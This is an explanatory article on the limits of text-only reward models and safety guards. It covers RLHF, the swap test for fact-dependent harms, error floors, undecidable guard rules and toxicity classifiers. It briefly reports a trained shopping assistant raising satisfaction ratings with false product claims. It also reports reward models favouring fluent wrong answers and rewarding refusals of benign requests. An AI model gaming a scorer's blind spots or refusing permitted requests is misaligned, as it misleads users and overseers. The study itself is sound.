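# Which undesirable outputs a text-only reward model can detect, and which require outside facts

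## What a reward model sees when it scores an answer

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers. Developers use the scores in training to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. Most reward models are themselves language models with a different final layer, and most receive only the prompt and the answer. A reader can recognise some harmful output, such as an insult, from the text alone, but a wrong date or a false accusation reads exactly like a correct one. Telling them apart requires records, such as archives and court files, that the reward model never receives.

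Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the release of ChatGPT made widely known. The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, now treats RLHF as one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after its initial training on bulk text. Post-training also includes training the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Developers use RLHF for qualities that are hard to specify in a program, including tone, helpfulness and much of what they mean by harmlessness.

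### The training loop

The standard method comes from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company trained GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. About 40 contractors labelled the data. They first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced a first version of the policy, the usual name for the language model being trained.

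The policy then wrote several answers to each prompt in a set of about 33,000, and the contractors ranked between four and nine of them at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. A second model, the reward model, learned from these pairs to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. The last stage did not involve the contractors. The policy answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy's weights to raise the score. Each round consists of one prompt, one answer and one score, and no user replies to the answer or acts on it.

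A policy trained only to maximize its score can drift into strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write the goal as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and its starting version. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

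Anthropic used a similar loop, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn. In one task they picked the more helpful and honest response, and in the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The company called its scorer a preference model, a common name for a reward model that learns from pairwise comparisons. In current practice, rankings also come from automatic checks and other language models, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *RewardBench 2*.

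Human comparisons are noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

### From comparisons to a score

The reward model learns from the comparisons through a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicted them. For a single pair the loss is:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeller preferred (w for "winner"), y_l is the one the labeller rejected (l for "loser"), and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for an answer y to the prompt x. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Applied to the gap between the two scores, it gives the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice. This way of converting a score gap into a probability is the Bradley-Terry model,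 from 1952. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is near 1 and very large when it is near 0.

If both answers get the same score, the predicted probability that the preferred answer wins is one half, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. This pushes the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers down, and the push is strongest for the pairs where the prediction was most wrong.

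The training loss depends only on the gap between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so no particular score means "true" or "safe". The gap does predict which answer people will prefer. Bai and colleagues found that gaps in their helpfulness model's scores matched how often people preferred one answer to another.

The formula also leaves out the labeller's reasons. Suppose a labeller checks a date in an answer against an archive, finds it wrong and rejects the answer. The training data records the two texts and which one was rejected, but not the archive page. Training strengthens whatever features of the texts help predict the rejection. The reward model may well learn something about this date, but it gains no way to check other dates.

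Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy's own probabilities can replace its score. The implicit reward of an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting version, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Developers can substitute this reward into the loss above and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The method adds no information, since the data are still pairs of texts and a choice between them.

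### Scalar reward models and judges

The reward models described so far, called scalar or discriminative, output only a number. *RRC* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the prompt and answer go into a pretrained language model as one sequence, and a final linear layer converts the model's internal representation of that sequence into a score.

A judge is a language model that assesses answers in words before it gives a score or a preference. Many judges are ordinary chat models with a suitable prompt, but developers also train models specially for the task. A well-known prompt, reprinted in the RLHF Book, tells the model to compare two answers impartially on accuracy, relevance, depth and other qualities, without favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first. The model must then give a short explanation, followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. The survey *Enhancing Large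 Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes hybrids that write a critique and then output a number. Another hybrid, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), combines quick scalar scoring with written reasoning.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that scalar models take little compute to run but don't explain why one answer beat another, while prompted judges have broad world knowledge but tend to favor style. Malik and colleagues tested accuracy by asking each model to pick the one correct answer out of four, and neither type had a clear lead. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average at 84.1. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 79.5. Both models date from 2025, and stronger judges have appeared since.

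Skywork scored 96.7 on safety and 84.6 on factuality, and Gemini scored 88.1 and 75.5. All 21 of the leading models that the benchmark lists scored lower on factuality than on safety. This is only weak evidence that facts themselves are harder for reward models to judge, because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. Some factuality labels may also be wrong. Malik and colleagues labeled an answer accurate or inaccurate when two language models agreed that it was, and spot-checked the labels by hand, so a mistake that both models made could have remained in the benchmark.

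Writing out its reasoning may help a reward model notice a contradiction or recall a relevant fact, but it doesn't give the model access to outside documents such as court records. *OpenReward* (2025) identifies missing knowledge as the main limitation of reward models on long, complex answers, and addresses it by letting the model call outside tools.

### What goes in and what stays out

A text-only reward model, whether scalar or judge, works from three things:

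- the prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation and any document that the user pasted in
- the answer
- its own weights, which hold whatever it absorbed in training

If a user pastes in a report and asks for a summary, the reward model also receives the report, so it can compare the summary with it.

A text-only reward model has some knowledge of the world because its weights store facts that it can use without looking anything up. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes conventional reward models as relying on "static internal representations stored within their weights". Because these representations are static, they contain nothing about events after training.

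A reward model also has limited room for facts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, but if the rate holds at 8 billion, a model of that size could store about 3.6 gigabytes. A training corpus of ten trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, is 40 terabytes. Even if the text compressed to a tenth of its size, it would be about a thousand times too big to fit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters. The reward model can also be much smaller than the policy it scores, which leaves it far less room for facts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, while the largest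 policy had 175 billion.

A reward model has no access to sources or records, so it cannot open a link in an answer or consult a register. The people who labelled its training data often did not check such things either. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Preference models can then favour wrong answers, as they did in one test pair on how US presidential elections work. They strongly preferred a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors and the wrong threshold for winning to an admission of not knowing. The correct figures are common knowledge and may well have been in the models' weights, so a model will not necessarily use the facts it has stored when it scores an answer. Bai and colleagues add that people had written the misleading response, while the preference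 models had trained only on text from language models, which may explain part of the failure.

The reward model's input also excludes the training corpus. The model may recognise a famous passage, but it cannot look up an obscure one.

A reward model may also lack information about the user's circumstances, which can affect whether advice is safe. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading chatbots and had a judge rate the safety of each response from 1 to 7, both with and without a profile of the user. The average rating was about 5 ("safe") without a profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable person with a combination of problems such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Adding up to five personal details to the user's prompt did not fully close this gap. The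 researchers did not validate the judge against human experts at scale, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

The scorer also has no information about what happens after the answer is given. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, which on their scale meant that customers were often buying products that lacked the feature they needed. In one case the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customers saw a simulated outcome before rating, satisfaction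 and real value both rose.

### Five sentences about Norbert Pellgrave

An invented case brings these gaps together. Suppose a user asks a chatbot who Norbert Pellgrave is, and the policy writes:

> Norbert Pellgrave is a pompous, talentless idiot. He opened Wexcombe Pier in 1987. At dusk the harbour put on its lights the way a widow puts on her rings, slowly and for nobody. In 2011 a court convicted him of fraud. He lives at 14 Tanner's Row, Wexcombe.

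Neither Pellgrave nor Wexcombe exists, but suppose they did and the following were true. Pellgrave opened the pier in 1991. The sentence about the harbour appears word for word in *A Ledger of Small Tides*, a novel still in copyright. No court has ever convicted Pellgrave of anything. The address is right, and he has taken care to keep it private.

A person could object to every sentence in the answer, but would need to know something different each time.

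| Sentence | What a person would need to know to object |
|---|---|
| The insult | What the words mean |
| The date | When Pellgrave opened the pier |
| The harbour at dusk | That the sentence comes from the novel, and whether the publisher allowed its use |
| The fraud conviction | Whether a court convicted him |
| The address | Whether he lives there, and whether he has made that public |

A text-only reward model receives the question and the five sentences. Its weights contain nothing about Pellgrave, and little or nothing about most private people. If he had in fact opened the pier in 1987, the model would receive the same text and give the same score. A formal test of whether a harm depends on outside facts starts from this observation.

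## A test for whether the text settles the question

Whether an answer is harmful can depend on the prompt x, the answer y, and facts w that appear in neither, such as what a court decided, who first wrote a sentence, or which medicines the user takes. The function h(x, y, w) equals 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. A text-only reward model receives x and y but not w.

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard card for documenting each way a language model can cause harm. Each card must state the conditions under which the harm arises, and these can include w. Some outputs are harmless to read and become harmful only when someone uses them in a particular setting. False information may be a high risk when a user asks about politics and a low one when a user is writing fiction. If the prompt says the user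 is writing fiction, that context is part of x; otherwise it is part of w.

The standard of judgement is part of h. Two people can agree on every fact about an insult and still disagree about whether it is harmful, because they are applying different functions. No record can resolve that disagreement, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement among OpenAI's labellers. The test below assumes that the developer has already chosen one standard.

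### The swap test

To apply the test, we compare the verdicts on the same prompt and answer under different possible states of the facts. The harm is fact-dependent if any two states give different verdicts, so that h(x, y, w₁) ≠ h(x, y, w₂). Otherwise, it is text-determined.

Here is the test applied to the answer about Norbert Pellgrave.

| Sentence | One state of the facts | Another state | Does the verdict change? |
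|---|---|---|---|
| The insult | He is a gifted engineer | He is as vain and inept as the answer claims | No, it is abuse either way |
| The date | He opened the pier in 1991 | He opened it in 1987 | Yes |
| The harbour at dusk | The sentence comes from a novel in copyright | Nobody had written it before | Yes |
| The fraud conviction | No court convicted him | A court convicted him in 2011 | Yes |
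| The address | He keeps it private | He prints it on his shop's website | Yes |

The text is enough to detect the insult if the developer objects to abusive wording, but if the developer objects only to *undeserved* abuse, the harm becomes fact-dependent, because judging it requires knowing something about Pellgrave. The address also differs from the date and the conviction, because a true address exposes him, while a true date is harmless.

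Documents in the prompt count as part of the text. Suppose a user pastes in a council report that gives the date as 1991 and asks for a summary. A summary that gives 1987 misreports the document, whatever happened in Wexcombe, so that error is text-determined. If 1987 is also historically wrong, the same sentence contains a fact-dependent error too, and the two errors need separate tests.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) contains the closest published argument. In its example, a user asks what a Dr. Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay in a 2021 study. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if there is no such researcher. But a model that sees only the question has the same probabilities of answering and declining in both cases. To be honest 90% of the time in each, it would have to report the conclusion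 with probability 0.9 and decline with probability 0.9, which is impossible because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

Mason and Anand apply the same reasoning to a supervisor that rewards answers but cannot practically check them. If an invented answer and a genuine one look the same to the supervisor, they earn the same reward, and training pushes the model in the same direction in both worlds. The paper confines this claim to systems already in use, since people who label training data can take the time to look things up. But a text-only reward model scores new answers without looking anything up, so the argument applies to it too. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), on the long-term memory of AI agents, proves a similar lemma for verifiers that cannot distinguish a supported record from an unsupported one.

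Adding more judges does not help if each one works only from the text or from an earlier judge's verdict on it. Mason and Anand prove that later judges in such a chain have no information that the earlier ones lacked. The proof does not cover a judge that looks something up.

### The best text-only score

Without w, a scorer can at best estimate how likely harm is, given the words:

p = P(harm | x, y)

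This is the best text-only score. Suppose the scorer must either flag an answer or pass it. Passing the answer is wrong with probability p, and flagging it is wrong with probability 1 − p. The better choice is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two, and choosing at random gives an error probability between them. Across many answers, no text-only scorer can have an error rate below the average of min(p, 1 − p).

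Statisticians call this floor the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines it as the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on a given distribution of data. For a text-determined harm, p is always 0 or 1 and the floor is zero, although a particular scorer may still make mistakes. The floor is highest, at 50%, when harm is as likely as not.

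Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, each saying that a court convicted a different obscure person of fraud in 2011. The answers differ only in the names, which give no clue to whether the claim is true. The claim is false in 300 of them. Given only the text, each answer has probability p = 0.3 of being false, so a text-only reward model does best by passing them all, and it is wrong 30% of the time.

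A scorer that can search court records might catch 90% of the false claims and wrongly flag 5% of the true ones. With 300 false claims and 700 true ones, it would miss 30 false claims and flag 35 true ones, so it would be wrong 6.5% of the time.

| Method | False claims passed | True claims flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 300 | 0 | 30% |
| Flag everything | 0 | 700 | 70% |
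| Check the record | 30 | 35 | 6.5% |

If a developer considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a lost true report, flagging everything becomes the better text-only choice, with a total penalty of 700 instead of 3,000. This protects the innocent but suppresses all 700 true reports, because the scorer still cannot tell them from false accusations.

The scorer also cannot rank the claims. It gives a true claim and a false one the same score, so choosing between them by score would find the true one only half the time. The record check flags only the false claim in 85.5% of such pairs, gives both claims the same result in 14%, and flags only the true claim in 0.5%. Reward models learn from comparisons and supply comparisons in training, so the ability to rank claims matters at least as much as the error rate.

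A score can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for this purpose. If 30% of claims are false, a scorer that gives every claim a 30% chance of being false is calibrated. Ushio and colleagues note that always predicting the overall rate is calibrated in this sense, however far that rate is from the right probability for a given case.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, give a bound that does not depend on how common the bad cases are. They studied AI agents that rewrite their own code and test the changes themselves. Applied to the conviction claims, the bound is:

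false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the evidence differs between good and bad cases. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both and 1 if it never overlaps. When the wording is identical, TV is 0, so the false-alarm rate and the miss rate must add up to at least 100%. Passing everything gives 0% false alarms and 100% misses, and a coin toss gives 50% of each. The record check has 5% false alarms and 10% misses, a total of only 15%, because it returns different results for most true and false claims.

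According to the rule in *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), passing a check multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the rate at which true claims pass, divided by the rate at which false ones do. Here the odds start at 7 to 3. True claims pass the record check 95% of the time and false ones 10%, so a pass multiplies the odds by 9.5, and about 96% of the claims that pass are true. A judge that sees only the wording, which is identical for true and false claims, passes both at the same rate, so a pass leaves the odds at 7 to 3.

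In practice, genuine and invented answers are rarely worded identically, so the wording may help distinguish them. Mason and Anand put 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, to four models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The invented answers tended to be longer, and length alone ranked an invented answer above a genuine one with an accuracy of 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. No combination of textual clues they tried exceeded 0.70. The models' uncertainty about each word as they wrote it did better, at 0.757, but a text-only reward model does not receive that information. The exact figures may not hold for larger models, whose invented answers may differ in other ways, but they suggest that using wording can lower the minimum error rate without bringing it near zero.

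More training data would not lower it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of two groups that overlap when a classifier uses one feature but separate completely when a second is added. Uncertainty may therefore be irreducible only for a particular set of measurements. *JUCAL* (2026) concludes that collecting more examples reduces uncertainty about the pattern, while measuring more about each example reduces the uncertainty that remains even when the pattern is known. A million more labelled conviction claims would only make the 30% estimate more precise.

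*JUCAL* adds that an extra measurement reduces uncertainty on average but can increase it in a particular case. A search of court records might turn up a fraudster who shares Pellgrave's name, and a claim that had looked unlikely would then seem about as likely to be true as false.

### Stored knowledge as a partial, dated copy of the facts

So far we have assumed the scorer uses only the text. If m is the knowledge it stored during training, a partial copy of w, the best available score becomes P(harm | x, y, m).

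If an answer dates the first moon landing to 1972, the error is fact-dependent, because the same words would be true if history had gone differently. But almost any language model has learned the correct year, 1969, and could flag the answer without looking anything up. Whether a particular scorer can detect a fact-dependent harm therefore depends on what it has stored, which the swap test doesn't measure.

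Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 conviction claims concern famous people whose legal history the scorer knows perfectly, and that 30% of the claims are false in both groups. The scorer makes no mistakes on the famous people but misses all 240 false claims among the other 800, so the error floor falls from 30% to 24%. Experiments are needed to measure how accurately models judge claims from memory in practice.

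Models learn famous facts most easily because those facts appear so often in training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing a thousand people's doesn't help predict the next person's. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained only on bulk text will get at least roughly the same share of these facts wrong as appeared only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, at least about 20% of the birthdays the model gives should be wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

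That result concerns models that write answers, but the proof relates writing answers to judging whether statements are valid. A model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging, with some corrections. A model that writes can avoid the problem by answering "I don't know", but a scalar reward model has to give every answer a number.

Labelled mistakes can put more of w into the weights. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) models the problem as a set of possible "worlds", each of which fixes which statements are accurate. A detector that sees only correct statements usually cannot work out whether a language model is making things up, but one that also sees labelled errors always can eventually. This is encouraging for reward models, which learn from rejected answers. However, the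 proof assumes that the detector will eventually see every possible statement with its label, and no training set comes close to that, especially for statements about private people.

The copy also goes out of date. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests AI agents on events more recent than their training, and the latest cutoff it reports for any model is January 2026. If Wexcombe elected a new mayor that May, a reward model with that cutoff would score an answer naming the old mayor the same in June as in April.

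A scorer may not use the missing fact even when it is supplied. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges a reference answer to grade against and found that they tended to rely on their stored knowledge when it conflicted with the reference. The problem almost disappeared when the researchers changed the reference to match that stored knowledge.

Judges can also rely too heavily on the evidence they are given. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had four models check whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents and, in some runs, an official-looking record of which had replaced which. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so that the record listed 24 replaced standards as current. Compared with having no record, having the damaged one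 reduced the number of these 24 outdated citations caught from 23 to 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 23 to 9 for GPT-5.5, from 17 to 9 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 13 to 0 for Gemma 4 26B.

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the detections they had lost, except for Gemma, but also led to more false alarms. The study covers one kind of document, so the size of the effect may differ for others. But court registers have gaps too, and a scorer that treats a missing entry as proof could do worse with the register than without it.

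### Three ways for a scorer to fall short

A scorer may fail because its input lacks the facts, because its weights lack them, or because it cannot compute an answer that follows from the text.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing facts. The first kind concerns the state of a particular system, such as whether a program runs or what a file now contains. If an AI agent reports that it saved a file, a judge cannot tell from the report whether the file is there. The second kind concerns the world in general, such as whether a dose matches the current prescribing information.

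A larger or more recently trained scorer might have learned the correct dose, in which case the input would not need to include it. Earlier training could not supply the contents of a file that an agent wrote a minute ago, so someone has to open the file. Pellgrave's conviction falls between these cases because a court register might record it, but a scorer is unlikely to have learned that entry.

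In the remaining case, the text contains all the information needed to answer the question, but the model may still get it wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". There is one, but in ten trials the model returned 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and counted reliably. More computation solved that problem, but it will not solve every problem of this kind. An encrypted message may have only one possible meaning and still take impractically long to decipher, and for some classes of question no program can give the right answer every time.

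### When no program can decide

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a theorem about the last possibility. They consider a guard, a program that reads each prompt and output and must always either block the output or pass it. A separate rule, which they call a policy in the everyday sense, specifies which outputs are forbidden. They represent this policy as a set B of text strings. A perfect guard blocks every output in B and passes all others.

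If the language model could produce any finite string, given a suitable prompt and random choices, then by Theorem 1 a perfect guard exists exactly when B is decidable. B is decidable if some program can take any string, finish running, and correctly report whether the string belongs to B.

If B is decidable, the guard can run the deciding program and block whatever belongs to B. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, we can use it to decide whether a string s belongs to B. We first try prompts and random choices one by one until the language model produces s. This search must end because the model can produce every string. We then give s and its prompt to the guard. Its verdict is correct because the guard is perfect, so this procedure decides B.

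If B is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected guard would decide B, which is impossible. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

The set of texts that contain a banned phrase is decidable, since a program can search for the phrases. The set of false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, which follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and so is the set of programs that would ever perform some harmful action. For example, a program could run an arbitrary calculation and delete a user's files only if the calculation finishes. A perfect guard would have to determine in advance which calculations finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all of them. Watching a running program and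 stopping it when it is about to delete something is much easier, and Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor can be perfect if it sees every action and can block it.

The theorem gives no lower bound on average error, because it ignores how often each mistake occurs, and infinitely many strings can have a tiny total probability. Amer and colleagues make this precise. For any distribution of outputs, some finite list of strings accounts for, say, 99.9% of what the model produces. A guard could store the correct verdict for each string on the list and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output, and it would wrongly block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a guard always exists, although no general method can build it for an undecidable rule. Real models also have a maximum output length, so they have only finitely many possible outputs, and a perfect guard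 is possible in principle. A low average error is less reassuring when users deliberately search for mistakes.

Two earlier papers reached related results. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argued that filtering a model's outputs by their meaning is undecidable in general. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are settings where no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones.

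Missing facts are a different problem from undecidability. The theorem treats the forbidden outputs as a fixed set of strings. False arithmetic fits this description because a false sum is false whatever happens in the world. By the swap test it is text-determined, even if no program can detect every case. But whether the sentence about Pellgrave's conviction is harmful depends on outside facts. Unlimited computing power would leave the text-only error rate for such claims at 30%, while a search of court records lowers it to 6.5%.

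Once the facts are fixed, a perfect guard for that one sentence is trivial, since either a program that always blocks it or one that always passes it will be correct. A developer who does not know what the court decided cannot tell which program to install.

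## Harms that can be read from the text

Insults, threats, hostile tone and toxicity (a broad term for rude or hateful language) depend less on facts outside the text than other harms do. A program can learn from examples to recognise abusive wording, such as the insult in the answer about Norbert Pellgrave.

### Learning from labelled text

To train a toxicity classifier, developers collect many comments and ask people to label each one as toxic or not. The classifier gives each comment a score s between 0 and 1. The loss is −log s if people labelled the comment toxic and −log(1 − s) if they did not, so training pushes scores up for toxic comments and down for the rest. A developer can then subtract the classifier's score from the reward.

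A text-only reward model can detect these harms because doing so depends on facts about language. Common insults appear so often in training text that even a small model learns what they mean, and their meanings change slowly.

A classifier still has to take the whole text into account. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a prompt and scores the response while a language model is still writing it. The paper reports false alarms on "crack" as the name of a pastry, "coke" as a drink and "kill the lights". In each case the surrounding words show that the meaning is harmless, so the classifier could have avoided the error using the text alone.

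The training data caused a larger mistake. In 98% of the unsafe responses in the first training set, the harm began at the first token (a word or part of a word), so the classifier could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. When the researchers tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. They then trained it on another 106,043 responses, including many that turned harmful partway through, and averaged the weights of the old and new versions.

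The classifier's average F1 across six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, about level with the best open classifiers that judge complete responses. F1 combines the share of harmful responses a classifier catches with the share of the responses it flags that are actually harmful, so a classifier with 83.6% on both would have an F1 of 83.6. The benchmarks include dangerous instructions as well as abuse, so error rates for plain insults may be lower.

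Reward models can take a similar shortcut. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports results for six small reward models trained for harmlessness. They were right in 96% to 100% of tests where the better response refused an offensive request, but in only 3% to 8% of tests where the request merely sounded dangerous and deserved an answer. They had apparently learned to reward refusals regardless of the request. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result mainly shows how one-sided training data can mislead a reward model.

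Much stronger judges also miss harmful responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compares several judges with human labels on 200 responses. Ten were harmful responses that an automatic judge had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. In a group of borderline responses, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful ones and wrongly flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so these are not typical error rates. The two human annotators also disagreed on 29 of the 200 responses, and one annotator's label settled those disagreements. Some of the apparent misses may therefore reflect a different standard of harm.

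### Contradicting a supplied document

A scorer can also detect from the text alone when an answer contradicts a document in the prompt, as in the council report example. It has to find the passage relevant to each claim and check whether the two agree. The answer counts as faithful if every claim agrees with its passage.

In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for this task. They took search queries with accompanying web documents, had several language models write answers, and used another model to label which answers the documents supported. They then paired good answers with unsupported or irrelevant ones. When the documents lacked the answer, as they did for some queries, the preferred response stated that the answer was missing. The training set contained only 4,000 pairs.

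The researchers tested these models and four general reward models on ContextualJudgeBench, where a model must give the better of two answers a higher score. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Reward models | Faithful answers to questions | Faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Four trained on general preferences | 71–77% | 61–68% |
| Four trained on document-based pairs | 83–87% | 67–76% |

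All the models received the documents, so missing facts cannot explain the errors. Training strongly affected whether a model used the documents. When Coman and colleagues repeated the training without them, accuracy across the whole benchmark fell from 70–75% to 52–57%. The general models were especially poor at recognising that a document did not contain an answer. One preferred the response that stated this in only 8% of cases, compared with 66–83% for the specially trained models.

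Summaries remained difficult after training, perhaps because all the training pairs came from question answering. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, since the task requires careful reading but no extra information.

### When the surrounding context is missing

A sentence's meaning can depend on the one before it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "They should all be killed", which reads as a threat unless the previous sentence is "I launched experiments with a bug in them". In that case, the writer only wants to stop some faulty programs. The paper calls the surrounding words the textual context, which a developer usually has and can pass to the scorer.

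Whether an output is undesirable also depends on the application. A news summary may need to report a violent threat that would be out of place in a customer service chat, and someone building a toxicity classifier may want a language model to write toxic examples. A scorer cannot distinguish these cases without information about the application, but here too the developer can supply it. Many recent safety classifiers accept a written policy along with the text, so the same classifier can apply different rules to a newsroom and a help desk.

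Social context is harder to supply because it includes the culture and history of the people involved and the attributes of the reader, which a developer often does not know when scoring an answer.

### The Perspective API

Rauh and colleagues use the Perspective API to show what happens when a toxicity classifier is used in a new setting. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched this free service in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It takes a short text and returns scores for toxicity and related qualities, such as insult and threat. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 29 papers that used it to filter training text for language models and 61 that used it to evaluate such models.

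Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that would probably drive someone out of a discussion. This definition concerns harm to a reader, while Rauh and colleagues point out that many language model benchmarks concern harm to the people described. The training comments came from sources such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, and people labelled them according to their personal reactions. The classifier scored each comment without the article or thread it came from. Its scores may mean little for a long passage of generated fiction, which is very different from these comments.

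According to Hartmann and colleagues, the published definition of toxicity required both rudeness and a likely effect on the discussion, but labellers were told that either was enough. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without giving users a version number or a record of changes. When researchers used a later version to rescore a well-known set of prompts, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by about half.

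Jigsaw will close the service after December 31, 2026, and offers no direct help with moving to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Hartmann and colleagues have published the service's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still compare new classifiers with it.

### Slurs, coded terms and disagreement

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves, although the same word would be abusive from an outsider. Whether the word does harm then depends on who is speaking and to whom, which the text may not show, so the harm is fact-dependent under the swap test.

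Classifiers that lack this information tend to score text by its words alone. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which the Perspective API over-flagged reclaimed slurs and African-American English. In Jigsaw's own early tests, even "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Filtering training data with such a classifier removes harmless text by and about these groups, which can make a language model worse at understanding them.

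The question is partly simpler for a reward model because, as Rauh and colleagues note, a language model is never a member of the group. A developer could decide that the language model should not use such words in its own voice. But people also use language models to draft their own messages, and the reward model would then need some information about the user.

Coded terms cause the opposite problem, because the words look harmless. Rauh and colleagues cite "international bankers", which some writers use to allude to antisemitic conspiracy theories. A scorer may have learned the coded meaning in training, but it won't recognise a code invented afterwards. It must also determine whether the writer meant the phrase literally. The rest of the text sometimes makes that clear, but in other cases the scorer would need the writer's other posts.

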